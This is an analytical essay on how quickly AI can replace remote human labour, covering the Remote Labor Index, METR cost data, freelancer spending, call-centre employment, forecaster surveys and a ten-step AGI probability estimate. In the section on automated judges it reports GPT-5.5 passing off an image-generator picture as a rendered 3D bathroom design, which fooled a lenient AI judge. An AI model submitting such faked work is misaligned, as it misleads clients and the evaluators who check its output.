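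Each project consists of a written brief, any files the freelancer started with, and the finished work. The freelancers also reported their price and hours. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours. The averages were $633 and 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour. That is close to the $25 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set as the cost of human labor.

The AI gets the brief and the files and must produce finished work. Three evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and judge whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass by majority vote.

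The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The researchers also rechecked every AI result that had passed, which is a better safeguard, although it wouldn't catch good work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

| Agent | Company | Published | Projects passed |
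|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | October 2025 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Manus | Butterfly Effect | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 15.8% |

Manus, the best agent in October 2025, passed about six projects. Freelancers had charged $1,720 for them, or 1.2% of the whole set's value, so Manus succeeded mostly on the cheaper work. Evaluators rated nearly half of all AI submissions as poor quality and more than a third as incomplete. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple interactive charts.

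Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported the jump in July 2026 and gave the top score as 16.1%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives it as 15.8%. By either figure, the best score had risen about sixfold in roughly eight months. Fable 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model.

Better test conditions, as well as better models, raised the scores. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 per project. The newer agents could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the money ran out. An employer could do all of this too, so the higher scores are still a fair guide to what AI can do.

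The 16% figure can't be applied to remote work as a whole, because freelance platforms sell a lot of design and animation, while most remote employees are in jobs like accounting, management and programming. The index also leaves out projects that require talking with the client or working in a team, and these are a large part of most office jobs. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the work they left out.

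The briefs probably also help the AI. The freelancer who had done the job supplied the brief, and the researchers checked that it was complete, whereas real clients often forget to mention things. But a real client can ask for changes to a first version, and the AI in the test had no client.

### Why GDPval gave a different picture

GDPval, a test that OpenAI published at about the same time, also compares AI with professionals, but its results made AI look far more capable. Mazeika and colleagues summarise them as near human parity on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Depending on which test they saw, readers in autumn 2025 could have concluded that AI was about as good as a professional or that it could do almost nothing a client would pay for.

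One possible reason is that GDPval tests pieces of work, while the Remote Labor Index tests whole projects. Suppose a project has five parts that all have to be good. If an AI gets each part right half the time, independently of the others, it completes only 3% of projects. At 69% per part it completes 16%, and at 87% it completes half. If so, a modest improvement on the parts could make the index rise rapidly.

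But if that were the main reason, AI should do worse on longer projects, which presumably have more parts. The Center for AI Safety found that the success rate is flat or rises slightly with the number of hours a project took the freelancer. AI finishes in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but it can't reliably transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

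The kind of work seems to matter more. Language models are strong at writing and web research, while much of the index requires an AI to look at what it has made and notice, for example, that a floor plan doesn't match the client's sketch. So both tests can be right about the work they cover. For the stand-in argument, this means there is no single level of AI ability to compare with a remote person's, since an AI may already be a good substitute for a remote researcher but a hopeless one for a remote animator.

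Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect AI systems that score higher to be more useful in practice. But they don't think a high score would mean that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

Their employer, Epoch AI, has since tested AI models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they expect of colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In an earlier attempt, in February, AI had failed every task that one senior researcher gave it.

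The 65% is a partial-credit score, so it can't be compared with the 15.8%. An analysis that meets two thirds of the requirements might save a colleague most of a day, or it might contain one mistake that makes the rest useless. In either case, it would fail under the Remote Labor Index's grading.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's published estimates of how well its agents do the tasks its own researchers give them. In October 2026, agents needed no human help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

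Here too, the kind of task matters more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If a researcher has ten tasks and delegates only the four best suited to agents, the agents may succeed on nearly all of them. If the same researcher later delegates all ten, the success rate may fall even though the agents are no worse. The figures therefore measure how often agents succeed at the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them, rather than what share of research agents could do.

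The figures also describe an unusually well-prepared employer, whose staff understand the models and keep most of their work in files that an agent can read. Even so, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

They clearly still want the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the agents. Taken literally, this means three people with agents are worth at least five without, though the question was hypothetical.

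### Three per cent of human cost

An AI that can do a job may still be too expensive to use. METR's test results allow a rough comparison of costs. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to measure the length of each task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

For recent frontier models in METR's data, the median ratio of the model's cost to the cost of paying a person for the same task is about 3% near the limit of the model's ability. This counts tasks the model completed that take people between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its time horizon. The model's cost is the number of tokens it used multiplied by a typical price per token. The ratio hasn't risen as models have moved on to longer tasks.

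The philosopher Toby Ord had reached the opposite conclusion, that the hourly cost of frontier AI might be rising exponentially. He took the spending limit per task at which a model reaches its full time horizon and divided it by the length of that horizon. But a model needs such a high limit mainly for tasks much longer than its horizon, so the method overstates the cost of ordinary tasks. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method would use a limit of more than $10 for a horizon of that length.

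The 3% figure covers only successful attempts. Including failures makes little difference for most models, but it raises the cost of several that reason at length before answering. The figure also omits the cost of checking which attempts succeeded, which matters more. METR can score its tasks by established rules, but an employer usually needs someone to review the work.

Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour gives an AI a one-hour task. The AI costs $3 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and the engineer needs ten minutes to check each attempt. A good result takes two attempts on average, which cost $6 for the AI and $33 for the checking. The total is $39, or 39% of the $100 it would cost the engineer to do the task by hand. A free AI would lower this only to 33%. The true cost is probably higher, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again.

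Employers can't yet leave the checking to another AI, at least for work like the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it passed about as many projects by older models as human evaluators did. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed only 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. To catch this, the judge needed to open the 3D model in the right program, which AI is still poor at.

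The cost comparison also looks much worse for freelance projects than for METR's tasks. Suppose a client lets Fable 5 try a $200 project first and hires a freelancer if it fails. With a 15.8% chance of success, the attempt saves an average of $32 in freelancer fees. The evaluators took about 11 minutes to judge each result, which would cost $11 if a manager paid $60 an hour did it. The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if the AI costs less than about $20, and its spending limit in the test was $150. Nobody has published what it actually spent on a typical project, but the client may well be right to hire a freelancer from the start.

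The result is very different for a client who knows which jobs suit an AI. If Fable 5 had an 80% chance of success on a $200 audio job, the client could pay up to about $149 for it to try and still come out ahead. Much of the skill in using current AI is therefore choosing which jobs to give it, and that takes time to learn.

OpenAI's own spending doesn't fit the idea that AI simply does human work at 3% of the price. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. At 3% of human cost, that would replace $80,000 worth of human work per researcher per day, which is surely more than OpenAI was paying people for before.

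So the agents must cost much more than 3% on real research, or do many things that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as trying every variant of an experiment. Probably both are true. Insofar as the extra work is useful, it suggests there is demand at very low prices that we can't see from how employers use remote people now.

### Firms that used to hire freelancers

The best evidence on what employers do comes from firms that bought remote labour before ChatGPT came out. *Payrolls to Prompts*, by Ryan Stevens of the expense-management company Ramp, uses card payments and invoices from Ramp's customers between 2021 and 2025. It covers firms that paid online labour marketplaces such as Upwork, Fiverr and Toptal in each of the first two quarters of 2022, and compares those payments with what the firms later paid OpenAI and Anthropic.

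At the end of 2021, the marketplaces received 0.66% of these firms' total spending. By the third quarter of 2025, their share had fallen to 0.14%, and more than half of the firms had stopped using them. Over the same period, the two AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85%.

The share that the firms spent on AI was thus more than four times the highest share they spent on online freelancers in the study's figures. This is a serious problem for Cunningham's former argument about online labour, though the comparison isn't perfect. Some of the firms probably build AI into products they sell, in which case their payments are a cost of supplying customers rather than a replacement for labour. Ramp's customers may also be keener on new software than most firms.

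Stevens got the three-cent figure from a narrower comparison between firms that had relied heavily on freelancers and firms that had used them little. The heavy users had given the marketplaces at least three quarters of their spending. They cut this share by 15 percentage points more than the light users did and raised their AI share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that they added $0.03 of AI spending for each dollar they cut from freelancers, though dividing the rounded figures gives about $0.05.

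The estimate is $0.30 for firms that had given the marketplaces 50% to 75% of their spending, but it is statistically significant only in the final quarter of the data. Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two estimates.

The $0.03 figure is probably too low. It leaves out payments to Google and Microsoft, and the wages of any engineers who set the AI up. It also relies on shares of spending, and when a firm starts with 75% or more of its spending in one place, that share is much more likely to fall than rise. If such a firm grew and began paying for rent and advertising through Ramp, the freelancers' share would fall even if the firm hired as many of them as before. The comparison would count this as labour that AI had replaced. Stevens also notes that the most exposed firms were already on a different trend from the others before ChatGPT appeared.

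Even at $0.30, AI would be much cheaper than the people it replaced. Ramp's data aren't the only evidence that hiring fell. *Payrolls to Prompts* is modelled on a study by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, which found large declines in freelance job advertisements for writing, coding and image creation after ChatGPT's release. Other research that Stevens reviews found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost both work and earnings. Demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for people who could build chatbots or machine-learning systems held steady or rose.

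A general slump in freelancing is an unlikely explanation for this pattern, because it should have hurt the chatbot builders too. The pattern also fits the test results, since writing was one of the first things AI did well. Coding fits less neatly because, although AI is good at it, firms also want people who can put AI to use, many of whom are programmers.

### Call centres

Call centres employ far more people than freelance platforms do, and their work is almost entirely talking and typing. If AI were replacing remote workers quickly, the effect should be visible in call centre employment. Revelio Labs found in October 2026 that call centres around the world had about 5% fewer staff than at their peak in December 2023. The fall started in rich countries, after more than ten years of growth.

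The Philippine industry's growth seems to contradict this. *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026), an article in The Straits Times, gives the trade association's figure of roughly 60,000 additional workers in 2025. That is growth of a little over 3% on a workforce of 1.89 million.

Both figures can be correct. The Philippine total includes accounting, medical records and other office services as well as call centres. Companies may also be moving the calls that AI can't handle to cheaper countries while cutting staff at home, in which case Philippine employment could rise for a while as the worldwide total falls. An American call-centre worker costs more than a Filipino one, so a company can save more by replacing the American with AI.

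A 5% fall in nearly three years is small for work that seems so well suited to AI. The figure may understate AI's effect, because employment would otherwise probably have kept growing, or overstate it, because companies had other reasons to cut staff. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, which found that companies had attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That is less than 0.1% of US jobs, and some of those cuts may have had other causes, since a company may find it more flattering to mention AI than falling sales.

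### Ability, use and delay

Individuals have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), reports that close to 53% of the population was using generative AI within three years of its launch. It estimates that Americans get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it, or about $500 per person. Most of this value would not show up in GDP, which counts what people spend.

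Businesses are moving more slowly. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that one in four US businesses uses AI, though more than three in five do in computing and publishing. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

The gap between these figures and the test scores overstates the diffusion lag, the time between a technology working and its being widely used. The lag begins only when AI can do the work at an acceptable total cost, including the cost of checking it. If an AI fails five out of six freelance projects and someone has to check every attempt, a firm that keeps its freelancers is making a sensible decision rather than adopting AI late.

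The gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for also depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose every firm takes one year to adopt whatever AI can do. Use will trail ability by 13 percentage points if the share of projects that AI can complete rises from 3% to 16% in that year, but by only two points if it rises from 16% to 18%. When AI is improving rapidly, the gap can therefore be large even if firms adopt AI quickly by historical standards.

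The survey figures are a poor measure of use because they count a corner shop the same as a bank, and a firm that drafts one email a month with AI the same as one that has closed a department because of it. Profits can also fail to reflect the benefit. If AI cuts every competitor's costs by 5% and they all lower their prices to match, their customers gain but profits may not change. Still, the fact that the figure stayed at 37% is some evidence of delay, because the models improved a great deal in the meantime and the first firms to use them well should have earned more before their rivals caught up.

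Measuring a lag properly requires knowing when AI became good enough for a particular job and when employers switched. Freelance work comes closest to providing both dates. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and *Payrolls to Prompts* finds that spending on the freelance marketplaces was shrinking by the third quarter of 2024, a delay of less than two years.

However, freelancers are the easiest remote workers to replace. Their contracts are short, their tasks come with instructions, and a client can stop hiring them by not posting another job. A firm replacing its own accountants has to redesign the work, find someone to answer for mistakes and dismiss people its managers know. We can't infer from the freelance market how long that takes.

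## Why forecasters disagree and what the argument implies for dates

Forecasters have to estimate both when AI will be good enough for employers to start adopting it and how long adoption will then take. Their dates range from 2027 to the second half of the century. But many forecasters are answering different questions, so two people can give dates decades apart without disagreeing.

### The forecasts and what they are about

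The most detailed growth forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

The survey described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. With moderate progress, AI can do almost all of the freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots do the dishes as fast as people. With rapid progress, AI outperforms every freelance programmer, customer-service agent and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap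 and reliable as people are today. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.0% a year between 2025 and 2029 if progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. The table shows each group's median forecast, first for the progress its respondents thought likely and then for rapid progress.

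| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The figures for 2045–2049 are more informative, because abilities that AI reaches only by the end of 2030 can hardly raise growth before then. Growth at the economists' 3.5% would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050 than they otherwise expect. That is a big difference, but 3.5% is far below the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI discuss. The median economist still gave a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7%.

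Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. Karger and colleagues also think respondents may have relied too heavily on the past because the survey prominently displayed historical growth figures.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a separate panel made in April and May 2026. The panel estimated when most of its own members would agree that AGI existed. The report defines AGI as commercial AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

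The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that this doesn't happen before 2100. When that is included, the chance by 2050 is only 40%, and it reaches 50% in about 2057.

The panel may also have been too cautious. Its experts predicted the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

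In Asterisk, Cotra and Lee gave dates for self-sufficient AI, which could keep growing without any human labour. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never arrives. Counting from 2026, Cotra's median is about 2036 or earlier, and Lee's is about 2076.

In November 2026, several people gave much earlier dates, but for AI that outthinks people rather than AI that can run factories. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, was at least most of a decade away. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an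 interview published three days after *The avalanche*, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the AI companies don't slow down.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, debated whether AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median for "full automation", which Patel's summary doesn't define, is 2040. That is much earlier than Erdil used to expect. The first chapter of Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu is called "AGI will take another 3 decades".

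### What counts as AGI

The panel's definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required physical work too, at $25 an hour or less. An AI that costs $125 for work a person does for $25 could meet the panel's definition, but hardly any employer would use it.

An easier definition of AGI means an earlier date for AGI but a longer wait between AGI and a large economic effect. Allowing AI to cost more than a human may not, alone, lengthen the wait by much. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling thirteenfold a year, as Epoch AI found it has since 2023, AI that costs five times as much as a human would cost the same as one in about eight months. A definition that leaves out physical work could add decades to the wait.

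The wording of a question can also change forecasts, even when the definitions are nearly the same. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for AI outperforming people at all tasks and 2116 for automating all occupations. It attributes the gap purely to the choice of definition. But an occupation consists of tasks, so an AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The researchers' answers were therefore inconsistent, which is a reason to distrust either date, especially when someone quotes it alone.

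The 2026 panel's answers don't fit together well either. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would be at least comparable to that of agriculture by 2040, but their median answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second is based on medians. Taken at face value, though, it means many experts think AI could transform society while still doing worse than professionals in some office jobs.

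That is a problem for the stand-in argument, which compares AI with a complete remote worker. An AI could be far better than any person at designing drugs but too unreliable to manage a calendar, and no remote worker is like that.

### Whether AI needs bodies

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human physical abilities to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. Lee doesn't think such a prototype exists yet. Cotra, who thinks the robots are limited mostly by their software, asked whether one should simply extrapolate if production doubled every year.

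Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year. If none wear out, there will be 10 million after ten years, 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. So Cotra's doubling is consistent with Lee's 10 to 20 years, and also with Cotra's own forecast if 10 million robots are enough for self-sufficient AI. On robots, Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether the doubling has already started with current models or can start only after someone builds a much better one.

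Lee would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids began to spread quickly, even ones with poor hands. If robotics advances quickly but manufacturers build few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that specialised machines are doing most of each job and people are still doing the rest. Erdil has made an easily checked prediction that, by the end of 2027, AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would support Cotra's view of the software, but it wouldn't show how often the robots break down.

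Cotra also sees a route that avoids humanoids, in which superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find some alternative to today's robots, but thinks this could take decades. If Cotra is right about this route, experience with teleoperated robots is of little use for predicting the date, because no remote operator could have invented such machines.

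### How far other work limits output

Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited AI for cognitive work would raise GDP by only 18% if other work stayed as it is. Anyone who accepts that figure must expect no large effect until machines can do most of the other work too. Someone who thinks remote work can replace on-site work more easily, as Barnett does, can expect a large effect before good robots exist.

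The rapid-progress scenario includes capable robots, so this premise can't explain the economists' modest forecasts if they took the scenario literally. Some evidently didn't. Karger and colleagues found that when respondents departed from the description, they most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They were imagining something close to the remote worker in the stand-in argument.

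The economists also gave reasons that would apply even with good robots. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, lists an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has.

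Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become, and much less about what a given AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, and concluded that Cunningham was wrong. More than 80% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for only 0.3%.

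Their result depends on the economists' belief that even rapid progress would raise growth only a little. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by 0.13 percentage points. If it raised growth to 30% a year, the same difference in probability would raise expected growth by almost four points.

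So Cunningham could still be right about people who already believe that AGI would transform the economy, since their forecasts depend nearly entirely on when it arrives. That date matters little to the forecasts of the economists in the survey, who disagree about how much a capable AI would change. The stand-in argument is relevant to that disagreement.

### How long adoption takes

In their written answers, the economists mentioned slow and uneven adoption more often than any other reason for modest growth. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably.

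The economists also forecast how much people would use generative AI at work. In 2024, it assisted with about 3% of working hours. The median economist expects 10% in 2030 and 40% in 2050. In the rapid-progress scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, those forecasts rise to 24% and 62%, so people would still do about three quarters of their work in 2030 without its help. But these figures count only hours that people work. If a firm closes a department and gives its work to AI, that work adds no AI-assisted hours, so the figures could stay low even with heavy automation.

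A long delay makes the economists' growth forecast for 2045–2049 ambiguous. If AI reaches the rapid level in 2030 and takes 25 years to spread, most of its effect will come after the last period the survey asks about. An economist who expects a boom in 2055 and one who expects no boom at all could both forecast 3.5% growth.

Lee's forecast also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI. Waymo has working self-driving cars, but Lee expects it to take years to replace most taxis because it has to build the cars and get permission from each regulator. An AI that works remotely doesn't need a fleet of cars and faces less regulatory delay. It could also help businesses adopt it by rewriting procedures and connecting old software, which electric motors could not do for the factories that bought them.

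Forecasters who use electricity as their model therefore predict dates decades later than those who use freelance marketplaces, where spending had begun to fall within two years of ChatGPT's release. This wide range of plausible delays applies to every forecast of economic effects, however confident the forecaster is about the AI.

### AI that does AI research

If AI can do AI research, each improvement might help to produce the next one. Erdil describes the strongest version of this feedback loop, in which the stock of computers and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but better AI keeps finding more efficient ways to use them. A decade of progress might then take six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, because the evidence so far doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will take over the whole research process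 in 2027, and thinks a large acceleration will probably follow.

The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. According to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026), METR found that the pace of Anthropic's AI research had roughly doubled since October 2025, mostly because the company used its own AI. But invertedpassion warns that Anthropic withheld many of the important figures from publication, and that a company about to sell shares to the public benefits from appearing to accelerate.

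Patel expects much more than a doubling of the pace. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel predicts that AI researchers made of software will fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one year. At twice the normal pace, it would take three years.

Patel agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything and says, for example, that GPT-6 can't edit video well enough to replace Patel's editor. But Patel argues that AI doesn't have to be good at video editing to do AI research, and that the models produced by that research will be better at most things, as GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. If so, measuring how well today's AI does remote jobs would give little warning of what AI could do two years later.

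Cindy Wu objected that researchers can improve AI quickly only at things they can measure, and that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a good measure. Patel replied that AI research already has general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. That answers the objection for AI research, but it is less convincing for jobs where only a client can tell whether the work is good. For example, the Remote Labor Index's automated judge was too lenient, so training an AI to satisfy it would have rewarded a lot of bad work.

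In *Lossy self-improvement*, written in March before METR's finding, Lambert (2026) accepted that AI was already speeding up AI research and expected at least a year of rapid progress, but didn't think it would lead to a runaway acceleration. A doubling is compatible with both Lambert's view and the runaway view, because both predict an early speed-up and differ over whether it continues.

This premise can bring dates forward more than any other, because AI researchers could also work on robots, chips and ways to introduce AI into firms. It also limits how long the comparison with a remote worker is useful. If AI passes human ability in 2029 and is far beyond it by 2030, the comparison holds for about a year, and the economy might not change much in that year under anyone's assumptions. After that, the delay would depend on how long factories and power plants take to build rather than on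 how employers use remote workers.

### The 0.4% as a product of ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combine nearly all of these premises in one calculation, which gives a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They estimate the probability of each of ten steps on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
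| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Manufacturers make cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
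| A depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for a contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. They set a harder test than many forecasters do, because they required the AI to be at work throughout the economy by then. They also admit that multiplying ten probabilities will almost certainly give a low number.

The robot step affects the estimate less than "Element 4" might suggest. Removing it raises the estimate only from 0.4% to 0.7%. The stand-in argument explains why the paper includes the step, but it isn't the reason the estimate is so low.

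Christiano mainly objected that the calculation requires success at every step, when success at some could make up for failure at others. Suppose five things affect progress, and each is equally likely to go better or worse than expected. The chance that all five go better is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But progress as a whole has a 50% chance of being better than expected, because a very good result in one area can compensate for poor results elsewhere.

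Sanders replied that the essay avoids this mistake by using conditional probabilities. For example, it assumes that companies would build chip factories much faster if AGI already existed. Conditional probabilities account for steps that tend to succeed together, but they don't help if a step is unnecessary, because the calculation still multiplies by its probability. The two authors did let one factor compensate for another when estimating computing costs, by combining the possible software needs with the possible hardware improvements. Christiano overlooked this at first but later acknowledged it.

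Fast learning is the clearest example of a step that AGI might not need. Christiano pointed out that people learn most physical skills within ten years, so AI that learned no faster could still be ready by 2043 if the algorithms came early enough. Thousands of copies could also practise at once. Even if physical skills proved unusually hard, AI could learn to do research first and use that to solve the rest. Sanders answered that algorithms invented in 2038 would leave only about four years for training, and that practice in the real world is slow and expensive. Self-driving software, for instance, had needed far more driving practice than a teenager does. Sanders was open to a figure higher than 40%.

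The 16% probability for cheap computation lowers the result more than any other step, and later events have made it largely out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. Even then, computers would be about 1,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, so an AGI would have to use about a thousandth of the brain's computation to cost $25 an hour.

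They were 80% sure that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and 10,000 times as much. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a thousandth is enough is about 17%, close to their 16%.

Since then, AI has become cheap at the work it can do. On METR's software tasks, successful AI attempts cost about 3% of what a person would cost. When Epoch AI estimates how many digital workers are possible, it assumes each needs 10^14 calculations a second, at least a million times less than the brain figure. So 16% is now much too low, though the step still isn't certain, because an AI that could do every remaining job might need far more computation than today's models.

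The 46% for chips and power also depends on how much computation each AI worker needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought production would be easy to expand if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. If each AI worker needs much less computation than they feared, this step becomes more likely. Raising both steps to 80% brings the final probability to 3.5%, and the essay had called even 3% unlikely. Raising the algorithms step to 90% and the fast learning step to 80% as well brings it to 10%. These numbers are only examples, but none seems extreme after the progress of the past three years.

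The last five steps would still limit the overall probability, because together they have only a 38% chance. But that 38% probably shouldn't stay fixed. In this calculation, a war or a new law counts as derailing AGI only if it delays AGI past 2043. If the technology is ready in 2040, a four-year delay is enough, but if it is ready in 2030, the delay would have to last more than 13 years. Faster technical progress therefore makes derailment by 2043 less likely, unless it also makes governments much more determined to stop AGI.

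### One date for AI, two dates for the economy

The following dates are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose AI that can do any remote job at an acceptable total cost arrives in 2030, and that a large economic effect means output twice what it would have been without AI. In the cautious version of Barnett's model, remote AI alone can't double output, even if half of the displaced workers take on-site jobs, so the doubling has to wait for robots.

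The table uses the two ends of Lee's range for the time from a good prototype to mass use. The shorter delay is similar to what happened with freelancers, and the longer one is a guess based on older technologies.

| Assumption | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level remote AI | 2030 | 2030 |
| First robot that is capable and durable enough | 2030 | 2040 |
| Years from that robot to mass use | 10 | 20 |
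| Further years for firms to reorganise | 2 | 15 |
| Output is double what it would have been | 2042 | 2075 |

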